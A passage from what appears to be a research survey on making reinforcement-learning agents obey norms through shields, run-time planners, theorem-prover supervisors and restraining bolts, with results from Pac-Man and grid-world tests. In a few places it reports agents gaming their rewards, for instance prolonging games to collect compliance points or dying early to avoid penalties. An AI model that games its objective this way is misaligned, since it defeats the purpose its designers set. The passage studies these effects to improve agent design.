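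A direct test would measure the effect of the same shield on the same task under several different penalties. Refuel would suit this test well. Suppose a gamble in a short episode succeeds 70% of the time. With 10 points for arriving and a penalty of $P$ for an empty battery, it is worth $7 - 0.3P$ points, so a penalty above about 23 points would make it a bad choice. The unshielded rover should then stop gambling, and the measured loss from compliance would fall to zero, but only because the score now counted violations. The shielded rover would still never arrive. A report that a shield causes no loss is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the score includes.

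The shielding experiments described so far date from 2017 to 2022, and their agents were small even for that time. In the 2025 drone simulation by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, allowing no risk lowered the reward, which is consistent with the result from Refuel.

### The car that stays in the garage

The same problem arises when a norm has strict priority over the task. The agent then minimises violations of the most important norm first, and considers anything else only to choose between options that are equally good on that norm. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler argue against this in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), because when some risk of violating the most important norm is unavoidable, the agent may ignore its main objective and all less important norms, even if pursuing them would increase that risk only slightly.

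Suppose a self-driving car has a one in a million chance of a collision if it makes a trip and no chance if it stays in the garage. If avoiding collisions has strict priority, the car never leaves, even to take someone to hospital, because the value of the trip would count only if both options were equally safe.

The rules for filters differ in this case. A cautious check that looks ahead to the end of the trip also keeps the car in the garage. So does the relative threshold, for any positive $\delta$, because the safest option has no risk. A fixed threshold of one in 100,000 lets the car leave. A cautious check that looks only one second ahead also lets it leave, since nothing can hit it in the first second. But that check then stops the car whenever another vehicle could conceivably reach it.

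The agent that never left its starting position in Neufeld's earlier experiment had a similar problem. A large penalty can have the same effect on an agent that is still learning. In Carr and colleagues' Avoid task, an agent loses 1,000 points if a patrolling robot catches it, earns 1,000 for reaching the opposite corner and loses one point per step. Without a shield, the agent settled on hiding in a corner before it learned that the goal was worth the risk. It stayed there for all 100 steps and scored −100, although the best possible average was 991.

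Making the trip a duty as well helps only if that duty can outweigh a small increase in the risk of collision. If it ranks strictly below the ban on collisions, the car will neglect it too. Neufeld and colleagues therefore let a large improvement on a less important norm outweigh a slight worsening on a more important one. This requires someone to decide how much risk a given benefit justifies. Choosing a strict ranking also settles that question, because it means that no benefit ever justifies any additional risk.

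The argument is weaker when the agent can do its task without any risk of violating the most important norm. The water-tank controller, for example, never has to choose between obeying the rules and saving energy. In such a case, the agent loses little or nothing under strict priority, and the designer does not have to choose a threshold.

### When a violation can't be undone

Zero tolerance is easier to defend when a violation is permanent. A repairable violation does limited harm, which a penalty can represent. If a delivery robot destroys itself in the corridor, it also loses all the points it would have earned later. If the shortcut gains 50 points and carries a 5% risk of this, it is worthwhile only if the robot would have earned fewer than 1,000 points over the rest of its working life. For a robot with years of work ahead, even a tiny risk can outweigh the gain from a shortcut. If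 the violation harms a person, perhaps no number of points would make up for it.

Repetition strengthens the case for allowing no risk at all. A one-in-a-million risk of violation seems negligible for one trip, but over a million trips the chance of at least one violation is about 63%. A fixed threshold above zero, applied to each trip, doesn't prevent this, but a rule that allows no risk does, however many trips the agent makes.

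Errors in the model also matter more when a single violation is a disaster. The designer has to estimate the probabilities before using a threshold, and estimates for rare events are often poor. If violations are reversible, the operator can count them and lower the threshold when there are too many, but after a disaster that correction comes too late. A cautious check at least doesn't require anyone to estimate how unlikely the disaster is.

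These arguments support zero tolerance only when the agent has a safe alternative, such as stopping or asking a person. A program about to delete files without a backup can usually wait for confirmation, and the delay does little harm. A car on a busy motorway cannot safely stop and wait. If every action carries some risk of irreversible harm, zero tolerance rules them all out, and the best a filter can do is allow the least dangerous one.

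A cautious check also does not reduce the real risk to zero, because it excludes only the violations it can predict from its model or definitions, as the unreported ghost at the power pellet showed.

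## Does planning ahead at run time reduce the cost?

The pellet ban was a substitute for planning. Neufeld and colleagues concede that banning dangerous places isn't a complete solution, because people may not be able to write workable rules for every dangerous situation. They thought a mechanism for planning ahead would be desirable but left it outside their study. *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) describes such a mechanism, which plans several moves ahead while the agent is operating.

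### How a one-step check leads into a trap

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner must not touch a cat. The robot and the cat can each move one cell per step or stay where they are. The robot is at the entrance to an alcove two cells deep, and the cat is two cells behind the robot.

A one-step check forbids a move only if the cat could touch the robot on that step, so it lets the robot drive into the alcove and on to the end. If the cat follows, it will be in the cell next to the robot after three steps. The robot might then touch the cat whether it moves or stays still, so every action breaks the norm.

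The cat needs four steps to reach the end of the alcove, so a check has to cover four steps to detect the danger. With that horizon, every plan that begins by entering could end in contact, so the check keeps the robot out. A check with a horizon of three steps would still let the robot in, because driving in and waiting is harmless for three steps. A deeper alcove or a more distant cat would require a longer horizon.

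### How a policy fix works

Adam and Eiter designed their method, policy fixing, for norms that appear after training, such as a new rule about how fast a self-driving car may overtake cyclists. The fix keeps the agent working until someone has trained a new policy that includes the norm.

By definition, a fix starts once the agent has broken a norm, and it covers only the actions after that. It therefore doesn't prevent the first violation. In their experiments, Adam and Eiter assumed that this violation had already happened, so the planner was active from the first move. At each step, it works as follows:

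1. The planner receives the current state and the policy's ranking of the available actions.
2. It proposes sequences of up to $k$ actions and calculates where each would take the agent.
3. It checks each sequence against everything the environment could do in that time.
4. The agent performs the first action of the best sequence, and the planner starts again from the new state.

Like the filter in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, the planner uses answer set programming. Each set of statements its solver finds describes a possible plan, and weak constraints penalize each fault in that plan.

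Adam and Eiter's main example is a game called Gardener, in which an agent has to cross a grid to a target cell as quickly as possible. The agent kills any plant or frog whose cell it enters. Plants don't move, but frogs can hop one cell in any direction at each step. After the agent has learned to take the fastest route, Adam and Eiter add a norm against killing.

Their sample program ranks plans by three criteria, in this order:

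1. the fewest steps at which the agent could kill a frog
2. the fewest plants killed
3. the closest match to the policy's preferences

The solver uses a lower criterion only to break ties, so the agent would trample any number of plants to avoid one step that might kill a frog, however unlikely the frog is to be there. The planner is therefore a cautious check that looks further ahead. It needs a model of what can happen, but not the probabilities.

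More formally, a policy fix minimises the worst-case total penalty:

$$\min_{\pi'} \; \max_{\sigma} \; \sum_{t' > t} p(s_{t'})$$

Here $\pi'$ is the altered policy, $\sigma$ is any possible course of events under it, and $p(s_{t'})$ is the penalty for a violation in the state at time $t'$. If several policies have the same worst case, the fix is the one closest to the learned policy. Adam and Eiter call a fix strict if its worst case is zero.

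A strict fix may not exist, which would leave the agent stuck, so Adam and Eiter used a version in their experiments that maximises expected reward minus penalties. They still set the penalty for a killing higher than the reward for any action. In Gardener, they also penalised plans that return to an earlier state, which discourages the pacing back and forth that a one-step filter can cause. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) also uses answer set programming to reason about penalties, but for emergencies in which an agent can achieve an important goal only by breaking a rule.

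The planner keeps choosing every action and never formally returns control to the policy, though it should mostly follow the policy's preferences when no norm is at stake. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) instead uses a model that includes probabilities to compute a whole new policy with the lowest violation cost.

The planner is limited because each plan is a fixed sequence of actions. Suppose the cat could enter a passage from either end. A robot that watched the cat could always leave by the other end, but no sequence chosen in advance is safe in both cases. The planner would therefore predict a possible violation that the robot could avoid. Planning again at every step reduces this problem because the next plan uses the cat's new position.

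### Fewer violations in Gardener and in a network

Adam and Eiter tested Gardener on grids of up to 100 by 100 cells. To save time, the planner considers only a window around the agent. On ten of the largest grids, each with 250 plants and 250 frogs, the results were:

| Horizon | Killed, window radius 3 | Time per step | Killed, window radius 5 | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 6.80 | – | 6.80 | – |
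| 1 step | 3.26 | 0.28 s | 3.02 | 0.42 s |
| 2 steps | 2.88 | 0.30 s | 2.62 | 0.51 s |
| 4 steps | 1.74 | 0.47 s | 1.66 | 1.42 s |
| 6 steps | 1.50 | 1.44 s | 1.68 | 6.53 s |

Looking one step ahead roughly halved the number of plants and frogs killed, and looking four steps ahead nearly halved it again. With the larger window, looking six steps ahead instead of four took more than four times as long and saved no more plants or frogs.

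The size of the window may be part of the reason. A frog and the agent can approach each other by two cells per step, so a window with a radius of 5 shows every frog that could reach the agent for only two and a half steps. A plan of six steps would need a radius of 12. With a smaller window, a frog that starts outside it can spoil the later steps of a plan that looked safe.

On grids with 1,000 plants and no frogs, deaths fell from 11.2 without the planner to 6.0 with a horizon of one step, and to 2.7 with a horizon of six and the larger window. Adam and Eiter don't report how often or how quickly the gardener reached its target, so these tests show how many violations the planner prevented but not what the agent lost.

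Another test of the method used a network router that can store 18 data packages. The router normally discarded whatever had gone unused the longest. The new norms forbade it to keep news for more than 10 time steps or to discard government content less than 20 steps old. With a three-step horizon, violations of the news norm fell from 5,290 to 370 across five simulated scenarios, and violations of the government norm from 287 to 88. All 88 remaining violations came from a scenario with so much government content that the cache filled up and violations were unavoidable.

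The router's task was to answer requests from its cache, which it did 25 times without the planner and 24 times with it. This suggests that the norms caused little loss, but the numbers are too small to show much.

### More wins in Pac-Man

The Pac-Man tests do measure the compliance cost. Adam and Eiter ran 1,000 games for each setting, using a policy that had learned to hunt ghosts. The medium maze has two ghosts and is the same size as the one in the supervisor's tests, while the large maze has four ghosts. Under the ban on eating any ghost, with a window radius of 5, the results were:

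| Maze | Horizon | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | No planner | 92% | 1,559 | 1.65 |
| Medium | 1 step | 91% | 1,209 | 0.02 |
| Medium | 4 steps | 95% | 1,262 | 0.02 |
| Medium | 6 steps | 95% | 1,257 | 0.02 |
| Large | No planner | 81% | 2,581 | 2.28 |
| Large | 1 step | 78% | 2,023 | 0.09 |
| Large | 4 steps | 85% | 2,156 | 0.05 |
| Large | 6 steps | 88% | 2,212 | 0.03 |

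Adam and Eiter note that the normative supervisor amounts to their planner with a horizon of one step. The results support this, since the supervisor's agent also won 91% of its games and averaged 1,210 points.

Planning six steps ahead instead of one reduced the points lost to compliance from 350 to 302 in the medium maze and from 558 to 369 in the large one. Win rates rose by 4 and 10 percentage points, respectively, which is too much to be luck in the test games. In both mazes, the agent with the six-step planner won more games than the agent with no planner.

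The remaining loss is smaller than the points the agent gave up by no longer eating ghosts, which came to about 326 per game in the medium maze and 450 in the large one. Extra wins account for most of the difference. Looking further ahead therefore seems to have recovered much of what the one-step filter lost, but not the points for eating ghosts.

The agent also did far better with the planner than under the pellet ban, when it won only 13.9% of its games. But the ban prevented every violation, while the agent with the six-step planner still ate about 20 ghosts in 1,000 games in the medium maze.

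It is less clear why the agent won more games than it did without any norms. Hunting may be dangerous because a scared ghost can recover while Pac-Man is close to it, so a planner that keeps Pac-Man away from scared ghosts may also keep it alive. Results under a looser norm, which let Pac-Man eat only the blue ghost, give this idea some support. With a longer horizon, the win rate did not rise in the medium maze, where that norm protects one of two ghosts, but it rose from 78% to 83% in the large maze, where the norm protects three of four. Running the planner with no norms would show whether planning alone makes the agent play better.

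### When the planner has the wrong model

In *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP-Planning on RL-Training for the FrozenLake and Extensions*, Schmitt (2025) tested a similar planner and got much worse results. In FrozenLake, the agent must cross a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. In Schmitt's version, it slips sideways on one move in five. A second figure, the traverser, follows a fixed path across the ice. Some tiles are cracked and break if both figures stand on them. The norms include staying off the traverser's tile and avoiding tiles next to a hole.

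Schmitt's planner assumes that the agent never slips and that the traverser stays still. Using it during training still helped on most levels, and on one it raised the share of successful crossings from 1% with plain Q-learning to 48%. But on a level where the traverser comes towards the agent along the same row, the share fell from 25% to 15%, because the planner sent the agent straight ahead and the two met on a cracked tile.

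Schmitt then added checks to policies that had finished training. One was a one-step filter. The other predicted the policy's next few moves and, if they would break a norm, replaced the next action with the first action of a new plan. These are the shares of successful crossings before and after adding each check, in three of the experiments:

| Level | One-step filter | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 60% → 60% | 62% → 67% |
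| 7 by 4 | 51% → 11% | 52% → 9% |
| 8 by 8 | 55% → 54% | 54% → 24% |

Fixing the policy at run time lowered the share of crossings in eight of nine experiments, though in one it fell only from 32% to 30%. On the 8 by 8 level, the planner lowered the share much more than the filter that looked only one step ahead.

Schmitt gives two reasons. The planner's model was incomplete, and so many norms were in force that the planner nearly always predicted some violation. As a result, it kept overriding a policy that had learned to cope with slips and with the traverser. He suggests that only the most important norms should trigger a new plan, but that the plan should still take all of them into account.

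Adam and Eiter's planner also overrules the policy whenever it finds a reason to, but it accounts for every move that a frog or ghost could make. This is probably the main reason the outcomes differ, though nobody has tested both kinds of model on the same task. Planning ahead relies on the model at every step of the plan, so a wrong assumption can do more harm than in a one-step check.

### What planning costs in computing time

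The normative supervisor is fast because it has few rules to process. Its prover's running time grows in proportion to the size of the theory, so with 50,000 rules instead of 50, it might take about a second instead of a millisecond.

Choosing a lesser evil requires a separate run for each available action. Nearly all the traps left Pac-Man with three actions, so the average of 45.6 milliseconds is about 15 milliseconds per action. At that rate, an agent with 1,000 possible actions would need around 15 seconds. Neufeld and colleagues expect the supervisor to be of limited use when an agent has to process large amounts of data very quickly.

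The horizon has a much stronger effect. In Gardener, the agent has four moves at each step, so there are $4^6$, or 4,096, sequences of six moves. A single frog also has up to 4,096 paths, which makes up to 16.8 million combinations, and each additional frog multiplies that number by up to 4,096. The work rises steeply even though the solver doesn't go through the combinations one by one. It also rose steeply with online shielding in Snake.

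Adam and Eiter kept the times down partly by simplifying the rules. Before it starts searching, the solver writes out each rule for every combination of values. On a 100 by 100 grid, a rule that compares the agent's cell with a frog's cell has 100 million versions for each time step. Comparing their columns and rows separately takes only 10,000 versions each. The window reduces the number further and makes the time per step almost independent of the size of the grid.

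Even so, preparing the program for the slowest Gardener setting took 55 seconds. The solver does this only once, before the first move, but a new norm would presumably require repeating at least some of this work. That would make it harder to change the norms while the agent is working.

In Pac-Man, planning took at most 54 milliseconds on average, even with the longest horizon, which is fast enough for the game. However, Adam and Eiter used a server with 24 processor cores, while the supervisor ran on a laptop.

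### When the answer comes too late

Planning time matters more for a car than for a turn-based game, because the car keeps moving while the planner runs. At 50 kilometres per hour, it travels about 1.5 centimetres in the 1.1 milliseconds that the supervisor's prover takes on average, and 90 metres in the 6.5 seconds of the slowest Gardener setting. Averages can also be misleading when there is a deadline. The prover's slowest answer took 97 milliseconds, nearly 90 times the average, and the car would travel more than a metre in that time.

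If no answer arrives in time, the agent can stop, act without a check or continue with an earlier plan. Stopping is suitable only where standing still is safe. Acting without a check removes the protection, possibly in the most complicated situations, which are likely to take the longest to work out.

An agent can continue with an earlier plan only if the planner looks more than one step ahead. The later actions have already been checked against everything the environment could do within the window, so the agent can perform the next one while the solver is still working. Adam and Eiter tested something close to this by letting the gardener take two steps from each plan. With a four-step horizon and the smaller window, the average time per step fell from 0.47 to 0.26 seconds, and the number of plants and frogs killed hardly changed, from 1.74 to 1.72.

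## Does training the agent on the norms reduce the cost?

Filters and planners correct a policy that was learned without the norms. If an agent learns the norms together with the task, its Q-values can reflect them, so it has less reason to follow a scared ghost into a dead end or wait next to a forbidden cell. Training can reduce only the part of the loss that comes from filtering. That part was at most 160 of the 398 points lost under the ghost ban, but it was probably most of the loss under the pellet ban.

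### Switching between two policies

In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues kept the two goals in separate policies. One learned from the game score alone, and the other from 100 example games by a player that avoided eating ghosts but made a random move 3% of the time. The second policy was trained using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards that would explain the behaviour in the examples. The inferred penalty for eating a ghost was about four times the penalty for losing the game.

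Another program, the orchestrator, chose which policy to follow at each step, based only on the distance to the nearest scared ghost. It learned to maximise a weighted sum of the inferred rewards, with weight $w$, and the game score, with weight $1-w$. At moderate weights, it followed the ghost-avoiding policy whenever a ghost was scared and the score-seeking policy otherwise.

The agent's behaviour changed abruptly with the weight. It ate many ghosts when $w$ was 0.215 or less and almost none when $w$ was above 0.22. The rewards roughly explain why. After the inferred rewards are rescaled to match the game's, eating a ghost loses about 930 points under them and earns 200 in the game. The combined reward is then $200(1-w) - 930w$, which turns negative at a weight of about 0.18. The orchestrator's choices also depended on later rewards, which may be why the behaviour changed at a slightly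 higher weight. Adjusting the weight is therefore a poor way to get an agent that eats only a few ghosts.

Unlike a filter, the ghost-avoiding policy controls every move while a ghost is scared, so it can steer away from a trap before the last step. But it depends on good examples and has no written norm to inspect or amend.

### Penalties from the supervisor

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* uses written norms, but the supervisor penalizes forbidden actions instead of removing them. During training, the agent may take any action. The theorem prover checks each action, and the agent receives a fixed penalty if the norms forbid it.

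The agent learns one Q-function for the score and another for the penalties. Neufeld tried two ways of combining them. One is a weighted sum, which requires someone to choose the weight. The other gives the norms strict priority, so the agent keeps only the actions with the best penalty value and chooses the highest-scoring of those. The size of the penalty doesn't matter under strict priority, because doubling it doubles every value in the penalty Q-function and leaves their order unchanged.

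Neufeld trained agents for 9,000 games in the 5 by 3 maze with one ghost and tested them for 1,000, with and without the supervisor as a filter. Both ways of combining the Q-functions led to the same policy:

| Trained on | Filter during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Score only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
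| Score and norms | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Score and norms | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The clearest evidence that training can reduce the loss from compliance is the difference between two agents under the same filter. When Neufeld added the filter to an agent that had never trained on the norms, the agent lost 416 points and about a third of its wins. Uneaten ghosts account for only 170 of those points. An agent that had trained on the norms lost nothing, because its extra wins made up for the ghosts it no longer ate.

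It even scored 6 points more than the unchecked agent, so either the difference is due to chance or the unchecked agent had not finished learning. The filter probably did so much damage because a ghost is always close in a maze of 15 cells, which makes the filter intervene often.

Training alone didn't stop the violations, and the agent still ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. With the filter, it ate one, when it collided with the ghost just as it ate the power pellet. The filter missed this violation because of the same gap in the definitions that had let one go unreported in 2021.

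In a larger maze with two ghosts, training made little difference to the score. The unchecked agent averaged 1,546 points, compared with 1,216 with the filter alone, 1,228 with training alone and 1,204 with both. Chance could explain the differences between the last three. The filter alone had caused little avoidable loss, so there was little for training to recover. Adding training to the filter did reduce violations, from 43 ghosts in 1,000 games to 21.

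An agent can learn a norm only if its features can represent the norm. In the larger maze, the features counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing their colours. When Neufeld added a permission to eat the blue ghost, the trained agent still avoided both ghosts and averaged 1,226 points. Once each ghost had its own feature, the average rose to 1,424. The filter worked even with the old features. In 1,000 filtered games, an agent trained on score alone ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones.

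### Counting violations

A fixed penalty is the same for every forbidden action, which is a problem when no action complies. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) shows this in the merchant game. Every action in a dangerous area incurred the same penalty, so the trained merchant fought its attackers, which was more profitable than giving up its goods.

Neufeld's solution was to count how many norms each action breaks. The agent now chooses in three steps:

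1. It keeps the actions with the lowest expected penalties over the rest of the journey.
2. Of these, it keeps the ones that break the fewest norms immediately.
3. It takes the most profitable action that remains.

With this procedure, the merchant gave up its goods. It also learned to break a norm early to avoid breaking it more often later. On a map with four dangerous areas, it could avoid the second only by going through two others, so it entered the second even though a compliant move was available. A one-step filter would have forbidden that move and caused an additional violation.

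The procedure still ranks the norms above the task. The same kind of strict priority kept Pac-Man in its starting position in the larger maze. Schiehl (2023) also found that agents trained to rank norms first learned to obey them and won most of their games in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but did not perform as well in a more complex one.

### Restraining bolts

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, trained agents on norms without a theorem prover. They adapted a safety technique called a restraining bolt, which rewards an agent for satisfying a formal specification. Such rewards work badly for norms, because an agent also complies with a norm when the norm doesn't apply, so it can earn points by making the game last longer. A normative restraining bolt instead subtracts points for violations and gives no reward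 for compliance.

In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues combined these bolts with neural networks that learned to play Pac-Man. The designer first describes how each norm can be violated, using linear temporal logic. For the ghost ban, the condition is

$$\Diamond(eat_{blue} \lor eat_{orange}),$$

where $\Diamond$ means "at some point". Temporal logic can also express deadlines. Another norm requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, and its violation condition is

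$$\Diamond(score_0 \land (\neg eat_{ghost}\; U\; score_{100})).$$

The operator $U$ means "until", so Pac-Man violates this norm if it starts at zero and eats no ghost until it has 100 points. The original supervisor's logic cannot express such deadlines.

Software then converts each condition into an automaton, a small machine that moves between a few states as events occur. The automaton for the early-hunting duty starts in a waiting state. Pac-Man fulfills the duty by eating a ghost. If the score reaches 100 first, the automaton enters a violation state and the agent loses points. The automaton then resets so that it can detect further violations. Under the ghost ban, for example, each ghost eaten counts as a separate violation.

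If $V$ is the set of norms that the agent violates in a step and $r_i$ is the penalty for norm $i$, the reward for that step is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - \sum_{i \in V} r_i.$$

The agent's input includes the state of every automaton as well as the state of the game. Without the automaton states, the agent could not tell a position in which it still has to eat a ghost from an identical one in which it has already done so.

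The designer also has to choose the penalties. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) describes a method for calculating penalties that enforce a given ranking of the norms. The method needed up to 256 GB of memory for two norms in a small environment, so Neufeld and colleagues used a search instead. For each set of norms, they tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 points. They trained five policies with each combination, tested each policy for 1,000 games and rated the results on violations and score. For the ghost ban, the search selected a penalty of 1,637 points.

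### More wins and fewer points

The test maze is 5 by 18 cells and has 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts. The highest possible score is 1,795 points, or 995 if the player eats no ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues used two common learning algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q-values with a neural network, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the probability of each action directly, in small steps. They trained 20 policies for each setting and tested each policy for 10,000 games, far more than in the filter studies.

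| Norms in training | Algorithm | Training steps | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 20 million | 84.16% | 1,490.06 | 3.71 |
| None | PPO | 20 million | 85.15% | 1,498.44 | 3.64 |
| Ban on both ghosts | DQN | 2.5 million | 93.06% | 868.94 | 0.009 |
| Ban on both ghosts | PPO | 5 million | 89.23% | 838.69 | 0.005 |
| Ban on the orange ghost only | DQN | 10 million | 89.92% | 1,213.73 | 1.96 |
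| Ban on the orange ghost only | PPO | 20 million | 87.68% | 963.06 | 0.76 |

With DQN, the full ban lowered the average score by 621 points. The agent lost about 740 points from ghosts but gained 119 from the rest of the game. About 89 of those came from winning more often, and the rest from eating more food or finishing sooner.

Most of the 621-point loss was unavoidable. No obedient player can score more than 995, so the norm accounts for at least 495 points of the loss. At most 126 points were lost because the agent played worse than the best obedient player would.

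The unrestricted agent won fewer games, probably because hunting ghosts is risky, but hunting still raised its average score. Losing 9 more games in 100 takes about 90 points off the average, while ghosts earn the agent 740. The ban made hunting unprofitable, so the agent no longer had a reason to take the risk. A filter can't change the policy in this way.

The different training budgets make the comparison harder to interpret. The unrestricted DQN agent trained for eight times as many steps as the agent under the full ban, so more practice can't explain the restricted agent's additional wins. But Neufeld and colleagues chose the restricted agent's training budget and penalty after trying many options, while the unrestricted agent had no penalties to tune.

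The results for the orange ghost again show that learning depends on the input. Permission to eat the blue ghost raised DQN's score by 345 points but PPO's by 124. Neufeld and colleagues think the chosen features made it hard for PPO to tell the ghosts apart.

### When norms conflict

The early-hunting duty and the ban on eating ghosts conflict, so Pac-Man must have broken one of them by the time its score reaches 100. Neufeld and colleagues ranked the duty higher, so the best an agent can do while playing normally is to eat one ghost early and none after that. They also tested a version in which Pac-Man must stop for one move after eating a ghost.

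| Norms in training | Algorithm | Games won | Average score | Games in which the duty was broken | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty only | DQN | 82.43% | 1,438.23 | 12.1% | – |
| Duty only | PPO | 83.17% | 1,441.45 | 5.6% | – |
| Duty and ban | DQN | 18.09% | 44.24 | 40.6% | 0.09 |
| Duty and ban | PPO | 81.67% | 908.84 | 3.6% | 1.03 |
| Duty, ban and stop | DQN | 77.43% | 855.75 | 11.9% | 0.86 |
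| Duty, ban and stop | PPO | 89.98% | 1,029.54 | 3.3% | 1.10 |

PPO came close to the ideal, eating 1.03 ghosts per game and rarely missing the deadline. Its win rate was about 8 percentage points lower than under the ban alone, and about 3 points lower than with no norms.

DQN won only 18.09% of its games under the same two norms. It fulfilled the duty in about 59% of games, which is possible only if Pac-Man eats a ghost in time or never reaches 100 points. Since Pac-Man ate only 9 ghosts per 100 games, at least half the games must have ended before he reached 100 points. If the penalties are high enough, the agent loses less reward by dying early or hardly moving than by breaking either norm.

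The conflict need not cause this collapse. Both algorithms had the same norms and penalties, but the penalties came from a search that used PPO. With a different set of penalties and norms that also required Pac-Man to stop after eating, DQN won 77% of its games despite the same conflict. The learning algorithm and the penalties therefore seem to have mattered more than the norms.

Training from screen images was harder still. With only the ban on eating ghosts, DQN agents that saw just the screen and the automata won 88% of their games and ate almost no ghosts. With only the duty, they won 65% on average, though the best trial reached 86%. Training failed with both norms. Neufeld and colleagues explain that the penalty for missing the deadline comes long after the moves that caused it, so the agent struggles to connect the two, especially when eating a ghost brings an immediate penalty.

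It is also debatable whether an agent should be penalised when it breaks a weaker norm to obey a stronger one. In the 2022 training method, an action that follows the stronger norm counts as compliant. This is reasonable for a driver who speeds to get a dying child to hospital. But *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* points out that an agent can also cause such a conflict, and without a penalty it has no incentive not to.

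### A less strict ranking

The search for penalties needs a way to decide which of two policies is better when each does better on a different norm. Neufeld and colleagues rate a policy by

$$\zeta = \frac{\text{average score}}{\text{highest possible score}} + \sum_i b^{k_i} c_i.$$

Here $c_i$ measures compliance with norm $i$, from 1 if the agent never breaks it to 0 if the agent breaks it as often as possible. The rank $k_i$ is higher for more important norms, and $b$ determines how much more each rank counts than the one below. A very large $b$ amounts to strict priority, which would keep a self-driving car in its garage.

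Suppose policy A breaks the more important norm in 4% of possible cases and the less important one in 40%, while policy B breaks them in 6% and 10%. If the norms have ranks 2 and 1 and both policies earn the same score, then compared with B, A gains $0.02b^2$ on the more important norm and loses $0.30b$ on the other. A is better only if $b$ exceeds 15. With $b = 10$, the value used in the search, B is better even though it breaks the more important norm more often.

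Neufeld and colleagues varied $b$ with the early-hunting duty ranked first, a ban on eating ghosts ranked second, and permission to eat the blue one. The agent can obey all of these norms by eating the blue ghost early. Raising $b$ improved compliance with the duty only marginally, while the agent ate many more orange ghosts, which raised its score. The stricter ranking reduced the points lost to compliance, but only by letting the agent ignore the ban that had been lowering its score.

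The search doesn't always find the best penalties. With a different set of penalties for these norms, DQN failed to hunt in time in 8% of games instead of 17% and ate 0.05 orange ghosts per game instead of 0.21, but it scored 41 fewer points.

### Compared with planning

Neufeld and colleagues compare their agents with two methods that rely on a planner. One is the policy fix. The other, from *OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025), builds policy fixes into the training of a neural network.

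| Method | Norms | Games won | Average score | Violations per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolts, DQN | Ban on both ghosts | 93.06% | 868.94 | 0.009 |
| Restraining bolts, PPO | Ban on both ghosts | 89.23% | 838.69 | 0.005 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | Ban on both ghosts | 89% | 824.84 | 0.06 |
| Policy fixes | Ban on both ghosts | 88% | 792.63 | 0.19 |
| Restraining bolts, DQN | Ban on the orange ghost only | 89.92% | 1,213.73 | 0.053 |
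| Restraining bolts, PPO | Ban on the orange ghost only | 87.68% | 963.06 | 0.024 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | Ban on the orange ghost only | 88% | 1,139.45 | 0.03 |
| Policy fixes | Ban on the orange ghost only | 74% | 899.71 | 0.05 |

Under the full ban, the bolts did best on every measure, though PPO led OFTEN-DEEPRL only slightly in wins and score. With only the orange ghost protected, DQN had the highest score but more violations than OFTEN-DEEPRL. PPO had the fewest violations but scored 176 points less than OFTEN-DEEPRL.

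The comparison is limited because Neufeld and colleagues took the other methods' results from Lopez-Miguel and colleagues rather than rerunning them, and gave their own agents more training. The table also has no scores for unchecked agents under the other methods, so it compares final scores, not how much each agent lost by complying. However, unlike both planning methods, the bolts don't need a model of the game.

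The 2022 filter isn't in the table because Neufeld and colleagues tested it in a different, 20 by 11 maze, where they say ghosts are easier to avoid. Even there, agents under the filter ate 0.02 to 0.04 ghosts per game, more than the agents trained with bolts. This suggests that training prevents more violations than filtering, but the filtered agents had practised for only 250 games with a few features.

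Comparing the losses as percentages would be misleading. The ghost ban lowered the score by 25% with the filter and by 42% with the DQN bolts, but the unchecked agent in the smaller maze had been eating more than twice as many ghosts. Nobody has tested the filter and the bolts on the same agent in the same maze. None of these training studies covers the pellet ban in the larger maze, where training might recover the most.

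### Training again when the norms change

If an agent is trained on norms, changing the norms usually means retraining it. Filters and the policy fixes of Adam and Eiter are meant to avoid this.

Neufeld and colleagues report that training one policy with the bolts for 20 million steps takes about five hours on a single processor core. A full search trains 500 policies, which takes about 2,500 core-hours for norms that need that much training. Many cores can share this work, and a small amendment to the norms may not require a new search. The 2025 version of the bolts also supports changes to the norms, but calculating its penalties takes too much memory for a game like Pac-Man.

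Training with the supervisor is slow because the theorem prover has to run at every step. Neufeld avoided this by building a table in advance that lists how many norms each action would break in every relevant situation. In the merchant game, the table took about half a second to build and cut training time by more than 99%. A larger norm base would need a much larger table, since the number of situations can double with each additional fact that the norms refer to.

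### No guarantee of compliance

A trained agent can still break a norm when it has a compliant alternative. Even with the penalty of 1,637 points, risking a violation for a 10-point pellet is worthwhile if the risk is below about 0.7%. The agent can also misjudge the risk. The DQN agents under the ghost ban ate about 9 ghosts per 1,000 games. That rate may be acceptable in Pac-Man, but not for a norm against injuring people.

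Violations by a trained agent are also harder to explain than violations under the supervisor. Neufeld suggests running the theorem prover only when a violation occurs, to produce the same kind of report as the supervisor does. But if the agent keeps breaking a norm it could have obeyed, the report can't show why it learned to do so.

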